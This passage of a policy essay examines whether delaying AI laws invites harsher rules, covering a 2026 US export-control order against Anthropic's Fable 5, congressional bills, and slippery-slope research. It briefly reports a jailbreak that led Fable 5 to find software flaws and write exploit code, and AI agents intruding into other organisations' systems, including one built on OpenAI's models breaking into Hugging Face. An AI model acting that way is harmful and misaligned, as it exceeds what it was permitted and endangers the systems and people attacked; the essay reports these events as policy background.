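In June 2026 the federal government went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory shutdown in ten days. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

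On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

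Press accounts differ on how long the export controls lasted. Bove (2026), in Fortune, reported two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported roughly three. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) settles the dates. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

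The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company for being unwilling to address the government's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

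For those 18 days, Anthropic faced a stricter regime than SB 1047 would have created, since SB 1047 had no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license to export something. Kessler testified that there was no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. Export law also restricts the release of technology, but someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the model's code or parameters. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

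### What commentators made of it

Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, imagined a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. Officials offer companies a voluntary safety check, one company skips it, a handful of patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country's rules go from far too lax for the risks to what experts find incomprehensibly strict. He thought the United States had just done the same with AI.

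Ball's remedy is a law passed by Congress that binds the government as well as the companies. The real Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, must explain itself in writing, and faces appeals. For AI, Ball wants independent technical bodies under public supervision, rather than an FDA, to judge matters such as how serious a jailbreak is. He argued that busy officials answered that question quickly in June, with little technical knowledge and a prejudice against the company concerned.

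Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose licensing of frontier models, also objected to the order. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), they called it worse than the licensing they had warned about, because a few officials had taken down a widely used product without a public explanation. They too wanted Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, run by civilian authorities. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argued that without a framework in law the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

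This agreement is narrower than it seems. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases, and Amodei had just proposed such a power. Chilson and Thierer expected the company to use the episode to argue for that, and they wanted to prevent it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House were more cautious than any of them. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence and standards the department had used and whether weaker models had the same capability, but they did not call for a new law.

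### How far the episode supports the delay claim

The episode fits Anthropic's warning in some respects. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, an alarming report arrived, and officials acted quickly and harshly on doubtful legal grounds. It is much less certain that an earlier law would have softened their response.

The most direct evidence that an earlier rule would have prevented the export controls is one anonymous remark. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the government might not have imposed the controls if a standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks had existed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* adds that Biden's AI order required companies to share their safety test results with the government, including results on jailbreaks, until Trump scrapped the requirement. But a typical light-touch law only makes companies share results and doesn't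 set a standard for which results are alarming.

A federal version of SB 53 would not have removed the Commerce Department's power over exports either. To prevent the June letter, Congress would have had to limit that power or set a standard that officials felt obliged to follow. Either provision could fit in an otherwise light law, but disclosure rules alone would not have prevented the letter. SB 53 was already in force in California, so the United States was not a clean example of a country without a frontier AI law.

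Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration offer a competing explanation, which Ball himself considered important. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it supported Democratic candidates. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. The cases were not identical, since Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not. But neither company was subject to a federal frontier AI law, so the lack of one cannot explain why the government treated them differently.

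The order also came from the executive branch, so it provides little evidence about how legislatures behave after a crisis. It lasted 18 days, while the laws Romano studied lasted for years. And it followed a report about a weakness in the safeguards, not an incident with victims.

The government kept some control after it reversed the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the government's go-ahead before the wide release of their latest models, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The White House denied that it had approved or disapproved OpenAI's release. But Kessler told Congress that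 companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

This is a small ratchet of the kind Higgs described. The formal controls disappeared, but companies were still expected to consult the government first. This suggests a narrower version of the delay claim, that without a statute the government may control AI through discretion and private letters, which companies find harder to predict than a law. Companies therefore have a reason to want some law, even if delay doesn't make the statute Congress eventually passes any harsher.

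### What Congress did after the agent incidents

Congress had its own chance to overreact between July and September 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were involved in several security incidents, including intrusions into other organizations' computers. In the best known, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

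Two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive and profitable systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, far above SB 53's cap.

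The bill has the kind of defect that Anthropic predicted hasty legislation would have. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the event that prompted it. Its central idea, a shutdown requirement, had also appeared in SB 1047 two years earlier. Romano found the same pattern in the events of 2002, when reformers used a scandal to pass proposals they already had.

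Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two later bills that would make developers or operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to bar the release of superintelligence, which they define partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to stop it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

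None of these bills had become law by early December. In mid-September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. A week later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Instead, the country had a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors.

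Members of Congress therefore drafted bills in haste, but none passed quickly. The obstacles described earlier, such as the filibuster and the possibility of a veto, impede severe laws after an incident just as they do at other times. The executive branch faces fewer of these obstacles, which is one reason the Fable 5 order took days while the Kill Switch Act spent months in committee.

Five months is too short to rule out a harsh law, since Sarbanes-Oxley came about eight months after Enron's collapse and needed a second scandal to pass. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to serve as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. It would assess an incident's causes before advising Congress, which could make the response faster and better informed.

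### The case that waiting weakens the rules

The opposing view is that delay makes the eventual rules weaker because the industry becomes strong enough to shape them. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control while its harms are still unknown, but by the time they are clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become expensive.

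Several arguments against the Fable 5 order relied on that kind of dependence. Anthropic objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The House members who wrote to the Commerce Department pointed out that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on such models. Froman worried about investment that assumes rapid adoption of AI, and AP notes that Trump regards the industry as driving the stock market. These arguments become stronger as more people use AI, and a company can make them against a strict statute as easily as against a sudden order.

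Companies are also writing standards that a later law might adopt. After the June order, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a way to score the severity of jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard the technique is to find. Anthropic hopes this work and its cooperation with the government will become the basis of rules for the whole industry.

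The criteria are sensible, and the companies know the subject better than almost anyone. But a government that lacks its own experts will struggle to reject what the industry proposes. The federal center that tests frontier models has an operating budget of $15 million and needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Axios cites.

The history of social media regulation supports this view more than it supports the delay claim, since years of federal inaction on privacy did not lead to a harsh law. Asad Ramzanali, a former technology official under Biden, told Axios that other countries had passed privacy, competition and transparency laws while the United States "didn't do any of it", which left it without a foundation for AI rules.

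But opposition to AI has also grown. Nat Purser, whose organization wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and states had passed laws. If she is right, the delay may have helped advocates of strict rules even without a disaster.

The result in the invented example depends heavily on the industry's strength after an incident. If companies could hold the response to 6 even without an earlier law, the average for passing nothing now would fall from 3.8 to 3.0. That is below the 3.4 for the most favorable light law in the table, so an opponent of regulation would do better to wait. The delay claim assumes that public anger after an incident overwhelms the companies' lobbying. Congress's failure to pass a law after the summer's incidents is some evidence against that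 assumption, but none of those incidents came close to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

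## How a light first law can lead to stricter ones

Supporters of SB 53 expected and hoped that it would lead to stricter laws, and opponents warned that it would.

### A warning and a hope

Shortly before the California legislature's final vote on an AI safety bill in September 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That act seemed to be a simple requirement to consider the environmental effects of development, but it later led to long legal battles that held up housing.

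Courts were responsible for much of CEQA's expansion. In 1972 the California Supreme Court held that it covered private projects that needed a public permit. SB 53 is less likely to expand this way because only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. But Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. SB 53 could therefore become more burdensome without any change to its text.

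The companies mostly did not argue in public that a light first law would lead to stricter ones. IAPP reports that OpenAI and Meta did not openly oppose the bill and that lobbying groups led the resistance. In August 2025, OpenAI publicly warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and asked California to align its rules with national and international standards (OpenAI 2025). Adam Thierer, a critic of the Fable 5 order, told a House committee that states were importing heavy-handed European rules, according to R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. Neither complaint is about light laws leading to stricter ones, and fifty mild state laws would make a patchwork even if none of them became stricter.

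Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* welcomed SB 53 and presented disclosure as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. MultiState (2025) called the law a small step that gives policymakers a foundation to build on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called it a first step and quoted Governor Newsom saying that it "does a little, not enough".

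The two sides' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Opponents have a reason to make a mild bill sound dangerous, and supporters need to persuade allies who want a stricter one that the bill is worth passing. Newsom already intended to regulate AI further when California had no frontier AI law. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* reports that when he vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If California later passes a stricter law, that intention may explain it better than SB 53 does.

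### How one law makes the next more likely

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defined a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. On this definition, it matters little whether a sensible line exists between the two decisions. Disclosure rules are easy to distinguish from licensing rules, for example, but future legislators may still decide to require licensing.

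A first law can lower the cost of a second. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% think the equipment is too expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fails, while plain cameras get 56% (70% of 80%) and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

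In AI policy, independent audits could be the later step, as face recognition was in the camera example. Auditors need a written plan to check a company against, and legislators have to define which companies the rule covers. SB 53 already requires such plans and defines the companies, so legislators would have less to add in a later audit bill. SB 53 would help less than the cameras did, though, because leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and someone would still have to pay experts to examine the models.

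Some people also dislike an unenforced law more than a strict one. In another of Volokh's examples, a voter would prefer to keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned he supports strict enforcement because he doesn't want people to ignore the law. SB 53 could produce the same reaction. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A legislator who voted against SB 53 might still vote for audits because he thinks a law should work once it exists.

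Laws can also change people's attitudes. Someone who knows little about a subject may reasonably take a law as a sign that experts found a real danger. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when the subject is complicated, many people have no strong feelings about it, and the public trusts the legal system. AI is complicated, and few voters rank it as their most important issue. The trust condition is harder to meet because many people doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

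The effect also depends on what principle people think the law established. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman stress that actions in law and public policy usually require a justification, and that the justification for one law may also support another. People can remember a broader justification than the one the legislature adopted. Brookings already describes SB 53 as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", although the statute contains no general duty of care. If legislators remember SB 53 the same way, SB 1047's duty of reasonable care will look like existing law rather than a new burden.

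Judges can also draw broad lessons from statutes. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed damages for wrongful death under maritime law, partly because legislatures had already allowed them in many other settings. A court hearing a negligence case against an AI developer could similarly look to SB 53 for evidence of what a careful developer does.

A series of small changes may meet less resistance than one large one. A legislature could lower SB 53's revenue threshold one year, raise its maximum fine the next and add audits later. Volokh argues that people often let such changes pass because they are busy or don't want to seem extreme, and that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Frontier AI companies are less likely to let them pass, because they have money and lobbyists. They would also recognize all three changes, which would restore provisions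 that the legislature removed from SB 53 to answer opponents' objections.

Passing a law can also change legislators' view of who is powerful. After the House passed the Brady gun control bill in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. Volokh explains that such "momentum" arises because legislators don't know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they infer a movement's strength from whether it won last time.

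SB 53 gave legislators mixed evidence about each side's strength. It passed despite industry resistance, but only after losing its strictest provisions, and Anthropic supported it. Volokh suggests that a bill in which each side wins something should not change estimates of either side's strength. The defeats of industry-backed candidates in 2026 probably influenced legislators more.

### Agencies, auditors and companies

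Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the ways a law changes the politics of later laws. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) is a standard account. Volokh describes the form most relevant here, in which a new agency or program gains employees and beneficiaries who want it to grow, even if the legislature meant it to stay small.

SB 53 gives few people a stake in keeping it. It requires no audits, so it creates no work for auditors, and it sends incident reports to an office that already existed. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under the law. SB 1047's new board and yearly audits would have given officials and audit firms a reason to defend the law and perhaps extend it. The mandatory testing that Amodei now wants would bring work to organizations like METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Policy feedback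 is therefore likely to be weak after a disclosure law and stronger after a law that requires audits or testing.

Regulated companies may also want a law to expand. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, according to IAPP. A company with compliance costs that its competitors don't have has a reason to want them covered too. A large developer losing business to smaller ones might therefore ask the legislature to lower SB 53's revenue threshold, or to repeal the law.

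### What required reports reveal

Supporters who see SB 53 as a foundation hope mainly that the reports it requires will provide useful information. Besides publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of certain risk assessments. If this material showed that companies often broke their own commitments, legislators would have specific grounds for imposing new duties. If a state office handled incident reports well for several years, it would also be easier to believe that the state could run a more ambitious program.

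Much of the evidence will not be public. Incident reports, catastrophic risk assessments and whistleblower complaints are exempt from public records laws, according to IAPP. The state's anonymized summaries of incidents will not begin until 2027. Brookings also asks whether companies' published reports will become boilerplate.

More information does not always favor stricter rules. Ten years of reliable reports with hardly any incidents would be a good argument for leaving the law alone. But reports with little substance would strengthen the case for audits, because they would support the complaint that nobody verifies what companies claim.

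### Anthropic's change of position

Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay is the clearest statement from someone who supported light laws and later called for strict ones. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. He justifies his earlier caution about detailed rules by citing Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily leave a company devoting 95% of its compliance effort to things that matter very little.

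About nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Amodei called for a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei thinks the country may need more aggressive rules if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he thinks it is too early to write them.

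Amodei attributes the change to the risks that models such as Claude Mythos Preview revealed. He adds that AI's early economic effects and a public backlash also helped make policymakers unusually open to action. He does not list the transparency laws among the causes.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the laws did much to change his mind. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about five months before the essay. Anthropic did not need a disclosure law to learn what Mythos Preview could do, because it had built the model. The federal government had no transparency law for frontier models, yet it also moved toward testing them after Mythos. This suggests that new capabilities were the main cause, though the comparison is rough because federal officials could read whatever companies published under California's law.

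The earlier laws may still make his proposal easier to pass. Like SB 53, it uses a computing threshold and requires incident reports, so legislators would be extending a familiar structure. That structure came partly from earlier policy, since SB 53's threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order, as Brookings notes.

An opponent of regulation may care more that Amodei changed his position than why. Volokh argues that it can be rational to presume against even modest proposals from groups that want broader ones, because most people cannot estimate the risk of each slippery slope separately. Anyone who opposed SB 53 because they expected its backers to soon ask for more was right about Anthropic. Amodei writes that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. Yet if Mythos would have led Anthropic to ask for mandatory testing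 anyway, defeating SB 53 would not have prevented the request, and would have mattered only if the law makes legislators more likely to agree.

### Clauses that make tightening easier

Legislators can write a first law in ways that make later changes easier or harder. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. These will bring the subject back to the legislature even without an accident, and supporters of a change may be able to cite a state agency. But the recommendations do not concern duties or penalties, and the department could propose covering fewer companies. An earlier draft would have let officials update coverage by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

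In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for delegating such decisions to agencies. Their example is SB 1047, whose cost threshold of $100 million made sense in mid-2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold in SB 1047 would have required a new bill.

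Winter and Bullock say the legislature probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups that the law would reach only very large businesses. The rigidity that would have made SB 1047 go out of date therefore also protected against the slippery slope. Lowering the threshold also doesn't always make the policy stricter, because if training becomes cheaper, a lower threshold may only keep the law applying to models of the same capability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047, but it also says SB 53's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition.

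Delegation is one part of Winter and Bullock's program, in which governments would avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate later. Governments would start with public disclosures and confidential reports. The "next step" would be audits of whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, a structure that Anthropic offered as a prototype in 2024. With such a rule, the legislature approves the light and strict stages in one vote, so an opponent should judge the bill by its strict stage.

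Winter and Bullock recognize the objection that officials given new powers may look for reasons to use them. They reply that reporting, testing and better hiring are not easily abused, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. They also expect a better-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency. Supervision answers the fear that officials will misuse their powers. But Volokh's mechanisms work largely through elected legislators, so it does not answer the fear that Congress itself will pass stricter laws. Winter and Bullock themselves urge readers who want stricter rules to support their proposals now and keep campaigning for more.

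### Whether the argument proves too much

A slippery-slope argument against SB 53 need not count against every law. Critics quoted in the published version of Volokh's article say that anyone who accepts one such argument will accept the next, until he has rejected all government power. But people accept police departments even though creating one could be a step toward a police state.

Volokh replies that each mechanism works only under certain conditions, which people can check case by case. Suppose 30% of voters want no law, 40% want a light one and 30% want a strict one, and voters at each extreme prefer the light law to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join the supporters of strict rules to pass the light law, then join the opponents of any law to block the strict one. The light law then stays in place as long as opinions and the size of each group stay the same. A slippery slope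 requires different conditions, such as voters who like a half-measure least, or a law that changes people's opinions or the balance of power.

Checking these conditions can rule out some mechanisms. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Both depend on the register, which police could use to find out whose homes to search and which may give them legal grounds to do so. SB 53 gives California nothing comparable. Officials can learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but the report does not give them the power to stop a model's release or make that power much easier to create.

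The checks still rely heavily on judgment. Volokh admits that empirical research on slippery slopes is hard, and he accepts that a first law can sometimes make a stricter one less likely. Blocking a modest law can also backfire if it enrages a public that wants something done. He suggests studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but the stricter law never followed.

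## How a light first law can hold off stricter ones

People rarely say outright that a light first law can hold off stricter ones. A company that hopes it will has little reason to say so, and critics who called SB 53 too weak mostly complained about what it left out rather than warning that it might prevent stricter laws.

### Critics and companies

Much of the criticism concerned amendments from the bill's last weeks. San Francisco Public Press compared the final text with the July draft and with New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed. The July draft required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. After an amendment on 5 September, they have to report a theft only if it leads to injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said a thief with full control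 of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag" and said New York's bill had closed the gap.

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies may redact trade secrets from the safety plans they publish, and the state has no right to see what they took out. New York's bill let officials inspect most redactions, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which San Francisco Public Press calculated as $20,000 a life if an incident kills 50 people. That per-life figure makes the law look weaker than it is, because the fine punishes a breach of SB 53's own duties and victims can still sue under ordinary law.

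None of these complaints amounts to the claim that a light first law holds off stricter ones. Tsalidis even thought a low fine was worth having, because companies would otherwise have no reason to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation came closer to the claim when it accepted SB 53 as a first step for California but opposed it as a national standard. Haven also came closer when she warned of weak compromises in Congress.

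The evidence about companies' motives is mostly inference. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

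Lehane's proposal could have limited how strict California's rules were in practice, even without a federal law. If California had later tightened its rules, a company could still have complied by following the looser agreement. SB 53 contains a much narrower version. The state's emergency office may accept a federal standard for incident reports only if it is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

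Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as protection for people who dislike regulation. At a hearing on 11 September, the Republican Assembly member Diane Dixon asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that if they did nothing and "something goes badly awry", the strong reaction could really squelch innovation. He was arguing that a light law can delay stricter ones, but he did not promise that California would stop at SB 53.

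Most of the large developers did not want this protection. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, though they would have had good reason to support it if they had expected such a light law to hold off a stricter one. Weakening the bill did not end the complaints either. In 2024 opponents had attacked SB 1047's liability rules and its effect on startups. By September 2025, SB 53 had no such liability rules and exempted small companies from most duties, but Transformer reports that the industry was now objecting to paperwork, exposed trade secrets and differing state laws.

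### Newsom's warning

The best-known warning about false reassurance concerned SB 1047, the stricter of the two California bills. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology," because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, while it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one.

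In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, his message still called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about where the technology was heading. He then convened the expert group whose report became the basis of SB 53.

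People who quote Newsom's "false sense of security" line as a criticism of light laws are misusing it, but his reasoning does apply to SB 53. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test spares some developers that SB 1047 would have covered. If a law limited to large models can falsely reassure people, so can a lighter law with similar limits. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway. His warning was only a conjecture, since he gave no evidence of how people react to such laws.

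### Experiments on relief

The warning is based on the idea that people who want something done about a problem stop asking for more once something has been done. In 2019 three behavioral scientists published six experiments that tested this idea, mainly on climate policy. The strict measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a "nudge", a rule requiring electricity suppliers to enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out.

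In the opening experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could also adopt the nudge, either alone or with the tax. Of those offered only the tax, 70% adopted it, compared with 55% of those also offered the nudge, counting those who chose both.

Later experiments varied the participants, the subject and the order of the questions. An asterisk in the table marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

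| Participants | Strict measure | Mild measure | Support for the strict measure when offered alone or first | Support when the mild measure was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online, ordinary description of the tax | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 72% | 63%* |
| Same survey, with the tax's costs stressed | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 46% | 38%* |
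| 802 online | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Same survey | Carbon tax | Retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 online | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 61% | 43% |
| Same survey | Larger Social Security tax | Retirement savings nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |
| Same survey | Larger Social Security tax | Retirement savings nudge | 64% | 54%* |
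| 757 online | Carbon tax | Green energy nudge | 70% | 60%* |

The retirement nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax. A mild measure displaced a strict one only when both dealt with the same problem, so a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain the effect. The effect also ran in only one direction, since about 86% backed the green energy nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first.

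In most of the experiments, participants rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, the researchers corrected this belief by telling people how little the nudge would achieve overall. Support for the tax returned to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

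In the experiment, people who learned that the mild measure was weak still supported it, but they stopped treating it as a substitute for the strong one. This result is useful to advocates who want both SB 53 and a stricter law. Critics who keep publicizing the gaps in SB 53 may be reducing the risk that it prevents stricter rules.

Voluntary action by companies can have a similar effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The result for activists matters most here because they would run the campaign for a stricter law. The industry-wide result suggests that a light law could relieve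 concern more than a company's promise does, since a law binds every company it covers.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies in which an announced change in corporate practice could increase public support for a law requiring that practice, though the effect depended on people's political views. The findings can be reconciled, because someone who sees companies adopt a practice may conclude that it is affordable and that everyone should have to follow it, without wanting anything stricter. SB 53 fits this pattern because it mostly required what leading developers already did.

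How advocates describe a small step may also matter. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) reviewed research on urging people to change their own habits for the climate. She recommends being accurate about how much a change achieves and presenting it as one step toward a larger goal. Supporters who called SB 53 a foundation or a first step were presenting it as part of a larger effort.

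### From survey answers to votes in a legislature

These experiments dealt with the environment and pensions, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. A law can ease people's concerns only if they have heard of it and think it deals with what worries them. Dean Ball, who expected SB 53 to pass, doubted it would calm anyone. He told Transformer that the average American would not trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk". According to the article, most people were worried about losing jobs and about chatbots' role in teenage suicides.

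Annenberg's surveys are consistent with Ball's view so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Trump signed his order on testing in June, yet the share of adults who thought the government had done too little did not fall between the spring and the summer. This is weak evidence, since the sample was national and many respondents had probably never heard of either measure.

The experiments also simplified the choice. The carbon tax researchers told participants in several experiments that nothing else would pass if they rejected the measures on offer, but a legislature can reject a bill and take up another the next year. Participants answered within minutes, with no lobbyists or party leaders to consider. A fall in support from 70% to 55% still leaves a majority, so it may not change any legislator's vote when few people choose candidates based on the issue.

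Relief probably matters more among legislators, officials and organized groups, who know that SB 53 exists. More than half of the policy school graduates had held a job that involved public policy, and support for the tax fell among them too. This result and those for officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues make it plausible that experts are also affected, though they too were answering survey questions.

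Legislators also run out of time. SB 53 went to the Assembly's appropriations committee alongside 260 other bills in the last month of the session. A legislator who has spent two years on frontier models can claim the law as an achievement and move on to housing or wildfires. The economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in 1972, writing that public alarm about a problem tends to fade once people realize what solving it would require. This can happen even if no one believes SB 53 is adequate. However, an accident can quickly reverse the effect, and SB 53's yearly recommendations may weaken it.

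### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a formal model of how companies can deliberately keep public concern from becoming political pressure. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether organizing politically is worthwhile. If consumers organize, they compete with the companies for influence over the law. Companies that anticipate this contest can find the smallest amount of voluntary restraint that keeps organizing from being worthwhile.

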